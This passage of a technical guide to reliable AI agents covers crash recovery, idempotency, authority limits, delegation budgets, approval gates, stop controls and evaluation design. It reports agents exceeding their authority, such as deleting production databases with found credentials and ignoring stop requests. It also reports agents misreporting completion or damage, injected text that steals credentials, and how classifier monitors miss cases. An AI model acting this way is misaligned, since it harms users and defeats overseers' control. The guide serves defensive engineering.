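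In a pilot of 17 such episodes, Trofimov and Novikov asked a small model to give each operation an identifier. After rewriting its code, the model gave the same operation a new identifier, so the duplicate went through. They also cite a study with injected crashes in which agents changed the identifier in 29 of 66 recoveries.

An alternative is to calculate the key from the content of the call. This would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries in the main sample. But in 30 episodes it would also have matched writes that the task required. For example, an agent that has emptied a shopping cart may need to add the same product again for the next order.

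It is safer for the harness to create the key once, when it creates the effect record, and to base it on something that identifies the job, such as "invoice for return R-207". A retry then reuses the key, while an invoice for another return gets its own. The harness should also store the exact request, because a model asked again might write $4,150 instead of $4,200. Li's billing service copies the rules of the payment company Stripe, so it returns an error if a key is repeated with changed details. The error prevents a second invoice, but someone still has to work out which amount is right.

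Keys also don't prevent a wrong action that happens only once. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6% of recoveries after a partly completed block did lasting harm, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an effect. The others deleted data unrelated to the task or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A monitor that looked for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm. Only 9 of the 200 sampled episodes came from 2026 models, so the rate may be lower today. The result is still a good reason to check whether the outside world matches what the task required after a recovery, as well as searching the log for repeats.

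### A replaced worker that is still running

Suppose worker A loses its network connection for ten minutes. The system treats A as crashed and gives its invoice task to worker B. A then reconnects and continues the task, because the system hasn't notified it of the reassignment. Each worker is behaving correctly given the information it has.

The ownership version solves this. A received the task at version 7, and the reassignment raised the version to 8. Every write to the task's records must carry the writer's version, and the store accepts the write only if that version is still current. A's write carries version 7, so the store rejects it. The store has to compare the versions and make the change in a single operation, so that the task cannot be reassigned between the two steps. Jarmak stresses that this check belongs where the write takes effect. A timer that marks A's claim as expired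 lets the system reassign the task, but it does not stop A from continuing to work.

An outside billing service can't check ownership versions, so requests to it should pass through a gateway that does. Even then, a request that worker A sent before the reassignment may arrive after worker B has sent its own. If both workers use the same idempotency key, the service will process only one of the two requests.

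*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) tested a similar mechanism by killing a worker while it waited for a reply. The replacement received a new attempt code and finished the task, and the system rejected a message that carried the old code. The test did not include a crash during an external effect.

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) shows what can happen without such a check. In LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, a run can pause until a person approves an action. When several processes resumed the same paused run at once, the approved action usually ran once for each process, so one approval could produce several invoices.

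### Anthropic's session log

Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, originally kept everything for a session in one container, an isolated environment for running software. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers also could not tell from outside whether a problem came from a bug in the harness, a dropped network packet or a failed container, and they could not easily look inside because the container often held customers' data.

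Anthropic then split the service into three parts that can fail separately. The session is an append-only log of everything that has happened. The harness writes each event to the log. The sandbox is the container where the agent runs code and edits files, and the harness calls it the way it calls any other tool.

If a sandbox fails, the harness reports a tool error to the model, which can retry in a new sandbox. The new sandbox starts from a standard recipe, so files in the old one are lost unless they were saved elsewhere. If the harness fails, a new one starts with the session's identifier, reads the log and continues from the last event.

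The separation also made the service faster. Previously, every session waited for its container to start and copy the code repository, even if it never used them. Now the model can begin as soon as the harness has read the log, and a container starts only when the agent needs one. The median time to the first token of a response fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile by more than 90%.

These figures measure speed, and Anthropic gives no comparable figures for recovery. The log also does not solve the invoice problem. If the last event is a request to the billing service, a new harness still needs a key or a query to determine what happened to the request.

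### Choosing where to resume

The newest saved state may be the wrong one to continue from. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an approved document, then saves an experimental edit that fails a required check, and then crashes. Restoring the latest version brings back the rejected edit. If the agent later repaired that edit, the finished document would not show that the agent had resumed from the wrong version.

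They propose that the system choose a starting point and a next action together, or decline to continue automatically. Even if an approved document is a sound starting point, a retry may still be unsafe because a payment request is unanswered. An approval may also have expired since the agent saved its work.

Restarting from work that has passed its checks matters more on long jobs, because agents get worse at repairing their own failures as the workload grows. *SkillHorizon* (2026) gave five models up to seven further checks to fix a failed goal. The average share of failed goals they fixed fell from 87.9% to 73.0% as workloads grew about sixteenfold.

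Many systems recover by replay: a new process reruns the program from the start and takes the results of completed steps from the log. This works only if the program follows the same steps each time, and a program that calls a language model may not. On a second call, the model might choose a different supplier contact or word the invoice differently, and the logged results would no longer match the program's steps. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) therefore recommends logging every model output and tool response, and reusing them up to the point of failure. Clock readings and random numbers must also be logged and reused. The alternative is to give a new agent the record of what has already changed and let it plan the remaining work.

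Agent frameworks differ in how they handle completed work after an interruption. Khan tested the July 2026 versions of five frameworks by interrupting small programs at fixed points, without using language models. LangGraph did not repeat completed tasks after a pause for approval, but it did repeat them after a crash, even when it had already saved their results. LlamaIndex Workflows reran the code before a pause, as documented. After a crash in the middle of a step, pydantic-graph could not resume. A builder who moves an agent to another framework therefore has to retest recovery, even if the agent's code hardly changes.

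### A workflow engine or a plain log

A workflow engine such as Temporal is software that records which steps have started and finished, handles retries and waiting, and gives the next step to any available worker. Jarmak suggests three questions for deciding whether a job needs one:

- Would a crash partway through lose valuable work?
- Does the job wait for outside events, such as an approval?
- Does it have irreversible external effects?

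If all three answers are no, a timer, a lock against overlapping runs and a fresh check of the source data are usually enough. Jarmak's example is a maintenance job that runs for about 44 seconds every two hours and can simply start again. If any answer is yes, the system needs durable coordination, but this doesn't require an engine. Instacart uses a queue in an ordinary database and saved snapshots that let another worker take over. It reports about 25,000 diagnostic runs a month with a 99.9% success rate, though these are its own figures and each run is a limited piece of work.

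For the invoice agent, the answer to at least the third question is yes. If it sends one kind of invoice through a service that accepts keys, a database table with the five records and a script that picks up unfinished tasks may well be enough. An engine makes more sense when a task crosses several services, waits overnight for approval and can fail at many points. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested replacing the worker process while a Temporal workflow was waiting for a person's approval. The new worker rebuilt the run from its history and finished it after the approval, without having the agent make its decision again.

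The same study shows that an engine can be hard to combine with an agent framework. A LangGraph program failed inside Temporal because it read settings from its environment, which Temporal's restricted workflow code does not allow. Running the whole program as a single Temporal step would have avoided the restriction, but the program would then have had to start over after a crash. Integrating an engine can also require a lot of surrounding code. One of Jarmak's integrations added 11,662 lines across 45 files, only a small part of which was the workflow itself.

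Steps run by a workflow engine still need idempotency keys, because the engine reruns any step whose completion it did not record. When Netflix moved its cloud operations to Temporal, engineers had to rewrite operations so that repeating them was harmless, which exposed existing retry bugs.

### Compensation is a new action

If the supplier receives two invoices, restoring the agent's earlier state will not withdraw one. Undoing an action returns a system to its earlier state, as when an agent restores a file in its own workspace. Compensating for an action means taking a further action to offset it, such as issuing a credit note for $4,200. The supplier has still received two invoices and may already have paid both. Li therefore counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

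The usual design for a job with several steps is a saga, which defines in advance a compensating action for each step that cannot be rolled back. If the agent books a courier and issues an invoice, and the supplier then rejects the return, the saga cancels the courier and issues a credit note.

Compensating for an operation that never happened creates a new error, so the system must first check what took effect. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) describes a refund tool that looks up the original operation itself and pays only if it occurred. The harness can therefore call the tool safely even when it doesn't know whether the original operation took effect.

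Agents also need limits on what they may clean up. In three of the harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov examined, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began. A compensation is itself an external effect and can crash halfway, so it needs its own record, key and authorisation.

### Stopping the process on purpose

The way to find out whether recovery works is to kill the process at chosen points. Jarmak lists five for each external effect, applied here to the invoice:

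| The process dies | Invoices at the supplier | Correct recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request leaves | 0 | Send the invoice |
| After the request leaves, before the service acts | 0, soon 1 | Resend with the same key |
| After the service acts, before its response arrives | 1 | Resend with the same key and get the first invoice back |
| After the response arrives, before the harness stores it | 1 | The same |
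| After the harness stores the response | 1 | Go on to the next step |

In every row, the supplier should end up with exactly one invoice. If the service doesn't accept a key, then in the middle three rows the agent should query the service, and ask a person if the outcome is still unclear. The tester writes down the expected result before the test and also runs the task without a crash for comparison.

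The test must kill the process exactly where the tester chose. A timer that stops it "about two seconds in" may never hit the gap between the action and its record, so the test should pause the program at a named point and then kill it. The process that replaces it may use only what would be available in production. Jarmak also recommends testing a deliberately naive version that restarts from the first step. If that version passes when killed after the invoice has gone out, the test is broken.

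The tester should count invoices in the billing service, because the agent's own records can look correct after a duplicate. According to the documentation for CrewAI, another agent framework, restoring a checkpoint would not rerun completed work, but in Khan's test it reran a completed step. The framework had rebuilt its state from the initial values, so its final total was right, and only a separate count of external effects revealed the repeat. Agents' reports are also poor evidence, since agents in Li's study reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

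Besides causing crashes, the tester should delay a response until after the retry has started, let a replaced worker try to write, and deliver an old worker's completion message after the new worker has finished. Several kills within one run can reveal problems that a single kill misses, such as a queue that grows with every restart. At least one run should also resume under a newer version of the software, since a task that lasts for days will probably go through an update before it crashes.

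## Setting what an agent may do

Good records and idempotency keys can keep an agent from sending an invoice twice, but they can't keep it from sending one it shouldn't send. For that, a system needs authority boundaries, which are limits that software outside the model enforces. An instruction such as "do not touch the production database" is not a boundary, because the agent can still change the database if the model misreads the instruction or loses it.

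### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to live systems, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). It could still write to the database during the freeze.

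The agent then said the data was permanently lost. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered it. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already described a rollback that covered database changes. An agent's report of the damage it has done can therefore be as unreliable as its report of success. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* lists database separation among Replit's fixes. If an agent can reach only a development database, the same mistake would destroy only test data.

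A similar case in April 2026 involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when a credential did not match. According to Botcrawl's timeline, the agent searched the code, found a token for the cloud provider Railway in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held production data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the backups were lost too and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

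PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model because the token worked across environments, Railway's interface deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups were on that same volume (TechSpot, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*). According to an article in the AI Incident Database (2026), the incident ended well because Railway later got involved. A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion, whatever command the model issued.

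These are single incidents, but *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often instructions alone fail, using 286 test tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Each task specifies the request, what counts as completion and which actions fall outside the user's authorisation, and the test environment deliberately leaves those actions possible. Across 6,864 runs with four models in three harnesses, agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% between configurations, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so a grader that checked only for completion would have missed the problem.

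The tasks come from known failures and put some pressure on the agent to overstep, so the one-in-five rate is not an estimate for everyday work. They are also short, with a five-minute deadline, so they do not test what happens when an instruction is lost during a long session. But the results show that agents often break an instruction in the situations where an operator most needs them to follow it.

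*DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether models choose to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Presenting the same decision in equivalent ways changed how often a single model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. A database account without permission to delete blocks deletions however the request is phrased.

### From a list of actions to a set of limits

Setting the boundaries starts with listing everything the agent could do with its tools, including actions the task does not need. The agent that bills suppliers for faulty parts needs to send invoices, but the billing service may also let it issue credit notes or change bank details.

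The builder then sorts the actions by whether the company can reverse them and by whom or what they affect. The list has to name operations rather than goals. In an example from *DelegationBench*, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent can reasonably move a file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, but deleting it permanently needs a separate decision. Read access also belongs on the list, since the PocketOS deletion began when the agent read a file containing a token.

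| Action | Can the company reverse it? | Whom or what it affects | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the return record and the supplier's contract | It cannot reverse a leak | Confidential prices | Allowed for this supplier only |
| Write a draft invoice | Yes | The agent's own files | Allowed |
| Send an invoice of up to $500 | Only by a credit note | The supplier | Allowed, up to $2,000 a day in total |
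| Send a larger invoice | Only by a credit note | The supplier, for more money | Approval gate |
| Issue a credit note | Only by a new invoice | The company's income | No access; a person does it |
| Change bank details | Perhaps not, once money has moved | Every later payment | No access |

The agent should get the least access that completes the task. A narrower tool is often the best way to do this. Instead of general access to the billing service, the agent could have a tool that accepts a return number and an amount and looks up the recipient itself. The agent then has no way to address an invoice to the wrong company, and nobody has to approve the recipient.

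Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sorts actions in a similar way. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that replaces most approval requests with automatic checks. Tools that only read or search run freely, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and new sub-agents go to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each one. The mode also suspends any user-written rule that allows all Python programs, since a program can do almost anything. A builder should judge a permission by the most damaging action it allows.

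An agent's access should end with its task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 44 of 695 cases as ones where users granted authority for one purpose and it gradually extended to broader activities. The paper links 28 of the 44 to agents carrying access from earlier tasks into later ones. If access has an expiry date, someone has to decide whether the next task needs it too.

Limits on money and time have to cover totals as well as single actions, or the agent could send a hundred invoices for $499. The harness should do the counting. A hard stop can still waste the whole budget if the agent has saved nothing by then. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, propose a reserve for saving a usable partial result. The agent may take a further step only if

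C + cost(a) + R ≤ B

where C is the amount spent so far, cost(a) is the most the next step could cost, R is the most it could then cost to save a partial result, and B is the budget. With a $30 budget and a $2 reserve, an agent that has spent $27 may not start a search that could cost $1.50. It has to write up what it has first.

### Passing authority to another agent

An agent that hands part of its work to a sub-agent also hands over some authority. This authority may narrow at each step but never widen. Otherwise an agent without permission to issue credit notes could obtain one by asking a sub-agent that has it. Tripathi and colleagues state the condition for a call in which agent i delegates to agent j:

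p_i ⪯ p_(i→j),  T_(i→j) ⊆ T_i,  Θ_(i→j) ⊆ Θ_i,  B_(i→j) ≤ B_i

Here p is a security profile, from Low to Very High, with higher profiles meaning stricter checks. T is the set of tools, Θ is the data and memory the agent may use, and B is the budget. In words, the sub-agent's checks must be at least as strict as its caller's, and it may not use tools or data that the caller lacks or spend more money than the caller has.

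To meet the condition, the system combines the caller's limits with the sub-agent's own. It takes the stricter profile, the tools and data that both may use, and the smaller budget. If either agent needs approval for an action, the call does too. Suppose a coordinator handles returns for three suppliers. It calls a billing agent, which in turn calls an agent that reads contracts:

| | Coordinator | Billing agent's own limits | Billing agent in this call | Contract reader's own limits | Contract reader in this call |
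|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Medium | High | High | Low | High |
| Tools | Read returns, read contracts, send invoices | Read returns, read contracts, send invoices, issue credit notes | Read returns, read contracts, send invoices | Read contracts, search the web | Read contracts |
| Data | Suppliers A, B and C | Suppliers A and D | Supplier A | All suppliers | Supplier A |
| Budget | $20 left | $12 | $12 | $15 | At most $8 |
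| Needs approval | Invoices over $500 | Invoices to new suppliers | Both | Nothing | Both |

The billing agent may normally issue credit notes, but not in this call, because the coordinator isn't allowed to issue them. The contract reader gets at most $8 because the billing agent has already spent $4 of its $12 budget.

The budget condition needs an addition when calls run in parallel. The coordinator could start three billing agents with $12 each, and every call would satisfy the condition although together they could spend $36 out of $20. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also require

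b_local + Σ b_(i→j) ≤ B_i^remaining

where b_local is what the caller keeps for itself and the sum covers every sub-agent it has started. If the coordinator keeps $2, the three billing agents can have $6 each. The system has to reserve each amount in a single operation, so that two sub-agents cannot claim the same money.

Under this rule, the coordinator has to hold every permission that any agent below it needs, so a mistake by the coordinator can do the most damage. A builder can avoid this by having a person or a trusted program directly grant the billing agent the right to send invoices for that job.

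In Tripathi and colleagues' own tests, a system built on these rules intervened in 94.8% of events that violated policy, and agents completed 86.9% of tasks. An intervention could be a refusal or a request for approval, which a person might then grant. Their proofs assume that the system's information is correct. If someone labels a confidential contract as public, the system will apply the rules for public documents to it.

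### Tracing access back to a person

The narrowing rule limits how much authority passes down a chain of agents, but a system also has to know whose authority it is. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, check this every time an agent asks for a resource. An agent may read a document only if all of the following hold at that moment:

- A person has permission to read the document.
- An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent.
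- The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the document, such as a project.

The framework adds these checks to a company's existing permission rules and leaves people's own access unchanged. A delegation can cover everything the person may do or only certain actions and resources. It can also depend on a condition, expire at a set time, limit how many times agents may pass it on, or require several people to agree.

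The system evaluates the whole chain of delegations at each request, so if one delegation expires or the person who made it cancels it, every agent that depends on it loses access at the next check. Ibrahim and Li contrast this with ordinary access tokens, whose contents stay fixed once issued.

In tests on artificial data with up to about 786,000 relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, which is negligible beside a call to a language model. Some checks were much slower, and in the largest test the average check took 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents. The framework leaves the designer to define when one scope is narrower than another. It protects only resources that agents reach through its checkpoints, so an agent using a token it found in a file, as at PocketOS, would bypass it.

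### Keeping credentials away from generated code

An agent that writes and runs code can read whatever that code can read. Anthropic's hosted service used to run everything in one container, so the agent's code could read the credentials too. To steal them, an attacker only had to plant text in a web page that got the model to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the credentials to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

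Anthropic now keeps credentials away from the agent in two ways. For code repositories, the service uses the access token to copy the repository and configure the connection while setting up the sandbox. The agent can then upload and download code without handling the token. For other services, the tokens stay in a vault outside the sandbox. The agent calls a tool through a proxy, which identifies the session, fetches the right credential from the vault and makes the request, so the credential never reaches the agent or the harness.

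A builder who copies the repository arrangement should check that generated code cannot read the token back from the connection settings. Searching the workspace for forgotten credentials before the agent starts is also worthwhile. Even then, keeping credentials from the agent only prevents it from using them elsewhere. The agent can still misuse a call that the proxy accepts, so the proxy should also limit amounts and recipients.

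### Why text cannot grant authority

A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably identify who wrote a given sentence. If a supplier writes in a letter that the finance department has approved a payment, the model may act as though the payment has been approved. The software that enforces a boundary should therefore look up permissions in records that only authorised people can change, and ignore any claim of permission in the text the agent has read.

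Ibrahim and Li give the example of a design document that contains a malicious instruction to push code to production. The instruction may influence the agent that reads the document, but that agent has permission only to read, so any attempt to push code fails. Another agent can push code only if it has a separate delegation to do so. The first agent's summary could still mislead an agent that has this permission, so actions with serious effects need their own limits, even when the agent that takes them never reads outside text.

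Filtering out attacks would not stop agents from overstepping their limits entirely. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with a planted malicious instruction and in 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures instead.

Messages between agents raise the same issue. A sub-agent receives the coordinator's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so any task looks as if a person had authorised it. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts, when it is still clear that an agent chose it. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes tool results and the agent's explanations so that planted text or persuasive justifications cannot sway the decision.

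### When an approval gate counts

An approval gate stops the system from proceeding until it has approval from an authorised person or check. It limits the agent only if a refusal blocks the action. If the agent has a credential that works without approval, the gate only notifies someone. For a $4,200 invoice, for example, the proxy itself must refuse any request that lacks a matching approval.

The approver also needs to see the recipient, the amount, the return record and the relevant part of the contract. The system should take these from the actual request and the original records, because the agent's description may contain the same mistake as the invoice. The approval should cover only that request and the state of the records at that time. If the amount changes to $4,250, or a colleague bills the same return in the meantime, the agent has to ask again. An approval should also expire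 and work only once.

A gate can meet all these conditions and still fail because the approver does not read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

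Anthropic published the figures to support making the classifier the default. The testers also were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own code. But low stakes do not easily explain why testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

The same data suggests that people give more attention to a few larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Many of those rejections probably reflected a preference for another approach, so the figure does not measure how well people notice dangerous plans.

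Asking users to set rules in advance can weaken protection against an agent's overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions, went beyond the assigned tasks.

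| Way of giving permission | Prompts per person | Total time | Out-of-task actions approved when asked | Out-of-task actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 40% | 60% |
| Model screens first and passes some to the person | 10.0 | 120 s | 46% | 54% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 s | 67% | 40% |

People who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. This postponed the decision until the agent asked, and they then approved most of its requests. Some of these actions may have been welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. But 35% to 59% of those asked, depending on the group, also approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later and without random assignment,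 so the differences between groups are less certain than the high approval rates.

A builder should therefore settle as many decisions as possible before the run, either by allowing an action within a limit or by removing the agent's ability to take it. That will leave few enough approval gates for someone to read each request.

### What a gate costs

Every gate slows down or blocks some good work. It is worth having when

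q · c · L > w

where q is the share of requests that would do harm, c is the share of those that the gate catches, L is the average loss from one of them, and w is the average cost of the gate per request, including delays and any safe work it blocks.

People in Yan's study who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each, which costs 13 cents at $60 an hour. If one shell command in 10,000 would do $5,000 of damage, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands saves an average of 7 cents per command, less than the review costs. A classifier that catches 89% saves 45 cents. If one in 200 invoices for $4,200 is wrong and a five-minute review catches half of these, each review costs $5 and saves an average of $10.50. The loss figures are invented, but they illustrate why a reviewer's time is worth more at a rare and expensive step.

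Automatic gates block some harmless actions and let through some that they should stop. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, its classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, or about four in a run of 1,000. After such a block, the agent usually needs one retry, because it gets the reason and looks for a safer method. The classifier also missed 17% of the 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as consent. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for important infrastructure.

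Waiting for approval can take longer than the review itself. An agent that needs approval at seven in the evening may have to wait until morning, so it should ask as early as it can and continue with other work. Asking also seems to go with better behaviour. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Nobody assigned agents to ask or not, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Users also seem to report too little asking more often than too much. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 276 reports of agents taking consequential actions without permission and 81 of agents asking unnecessarily, though people may be more likely to report damage than annoyance.

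### Stopping a run

Some mistakes become visible only while the agent is making them. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent began deleting messages instead. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) says that her instruction was probably lost when the agent condensed a large inbox to fit the model's context. Yue used her phone to tell the agent to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer.

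A stop control has to work on the software around the model, because telling the model to stop is only another instruction. The control blocks new tool calls, revokes the agent's access and then ends the process. Revoking access should not depend on reaching the process, which may be on an unreachable machine. The control must also cover sub-agents, and Ibrahim and Li's framework makes this possible by cancelling the delegation at the top of the chain. Requests already sent may still take effect, so someone has to check the records before the work resumes.

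The person who delegated a task, the operator on duty, and whoever is responsible for a system the task affects should each be able to stop it without anyone else's approval, because an unnecessary stop usually only delays the work. The head of billing, for instance, should be able to stop all invoices without first finding out which agent is sending them. Only someone with authority over the task should be able to restart it. If stopping halfway is dangerous, as it is when moving a database, the builder has to define in advance where the agent can safely stop.

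Software should be able to stop a run too. Claude Code's auto mode halts the agent after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session and hands control to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

The team should test the stop control from a phone while the agent is busy, and count the actions that take effect after someone presses stop. If an agent deletes one email a second and the control takes 30 seconds to work, the user loses another 30 emails.

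## Building an evaluation suite

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tasks, environments and graders that a team uses to test the whole agent before and after each change. A grader is the test, model or person that decides whether a result passes. The suite is useful only if its results predict how the agent will do on real work, so the tasks have to resemble that work and the graders have to judge the agent's results correctly.

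### Choosing the tasks

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A small set is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Developers can find tasks in the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks they already do by hand. Jarmak starts with five to ten pieces of finished work whose starting state the team can reconstruct. For the agent that bills suppliers for faulty parts, these could be returns from last quarter, including some that a clerk got wrong.

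Finished work is a biased sample because it omits abandoned jobs and favours those with good records. The team should therefore list the kinds of request the agent will receive, estimate how common each is, and check which ones the sample lacks. The tasks should also match the scale of the real work. Jarmak notes that most coding benchmarks confine each task to one repository, whereas a change in a large company may affect four repositories, and the hard part may be finding the right code. High scores on general tests also may not predict good performance on the team's own tasks. In one practitioner's account, a model near the 90th percentile on a general reasoning test failed basic mortgage-underwriting tasks.

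Anthropic describes a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The task description must also mention everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, even though the tests looked for it in one particular place. A reference solution that passes every grader shows that the task is possible. If a strong model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task is probably broken.

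The team should store each request with its starting data, permitted tools, limits and grader, under one version number. Changing any of these creates a different task, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones.

### Cases where the agent should hold back

If every task calls for an action, an agent that always acts can get full marks. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether agents act unnecessarily by giving them reports of bugs that were already fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. Across ten tasks with five runs each, all four models edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs, with GPT-5 doing so least often. The sample is small and the models are no longer the newest, but any team can copy the method by putting the finished result into a task's starting data.

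The suite also needs cases where holding back is wrong, or the team may end up with an agent that asks about everything. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that the model could answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. For the billing agent, which may send invoices of up to $500 without approval, the cases might include:

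| Situation | Right response | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Parts worth $380, and all records agree | Send the invoice | One invoice, with the right supplier and amount |
| A colleague has already invoiced this return | Stop and report it | Still only one invoice |
| The contract lists two prices for the part | Ask which one applies | No invoice, and a question that gives both prices |
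| Parts worth $4,200 | Request approval | No invoice before approval, and one afterwards |
| A supplier's letter claims that finance has approved a credit note | Decline to issue it | No credit note and no attempt to create one |
| The price is unusual, but the contract is clear | Send the invoice | One invoice and no question to staff |

### Fixing the environment

Every run should start from the same snapshot, and the harness should discard everything the run leaves behind, because leftover files can make an agent look better than it is. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials. The reset also has to cover connected services. The billing agent needs a test copy of the billing service, and the harness has to restore it before each run, or the second run will find the first run's invoice.

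Shared limits can also distort results. If a machine has too little memory for a task, several runs may fail for that reason and make the agent look worse than it is. Jarmak recommends recording which limit ended a run. Leaving infrastructure failures out of the agent's score can still distort it, because the remaining runs may not be typical.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) lost 151 of its 240 tasks this way. The researchers planned 5,040 runs, one for each of 21 combinations of model and harness on each task, but 1,197 runs ended abnormally or did not finish. To compare the combinations fairly, they dropped every task with missing runs, which left 89. If the failures had been spread at random, almost no task would have had a full set of runs, so they were probably concentrated on certain tasks. The remaining 89 may therefore be easier to run than the ones dropped.

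The harness is also part of the test conditions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro of 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, and argue that harnesses often matter more than models on long tasks. That is probably too strong as a general claim, because Liu and Han's comparison with reruns found much smaller average differences between harnesses for newer models. But a team still has to test the harness and settings it will use in production, because the difference for its own combination may be much larger than average.

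A fault in the test setup can look like progress. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who measured a large improvement in a newer model. Before reporting it, he read the traces, the step-by-step records of the runs. The newer model tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. After he fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

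### Grading the outcome

An agent that books flights may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked. The grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Mehta measured how far apart these two signals can be, and is the original source of the case in which a model always submitted work but an outside check accepted only 44% of it. In the main experiment, four models each attempted 50 real software problems five times:

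| Model | Runs in which it submitted work | Runs that passed the project's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% |

The 44% therefore comes from GPT-5's 250 runs. The full set of 1,750 also includes 250 runs for each of the other three models and 750 runs that tested changes to the prompt. An operator who counted submissions would have ranked Gemini last, although it solved more problems than GPT-5.

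Consistent results could also be wrong. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted work in all five runs and failed every time, usually with similar wrong fixes. In one task, the right fix was to remove an automatic data conversion, but GPT-5 and Claude both left it in place and added a warning about it in every run. Telling GPT-5 to explain its understanding of the bug before editing raised its success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%.

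The grader for the billing agent should query the test billing service for the invoice's recipient and amount, then compare all other records with the starting snapshot to catch changes that nobody requested. Anthropic advises against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect. Forbidden actions are an exception. Reading another supplier's contract, for example, does not change the final data, so the grader has to look for it in the log of tool calls.

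Anthropic also recommends partial credit, because an agent that identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. The team should still report the share of tasks completed in full alongside the average score.

### Executable tests, model graders and people

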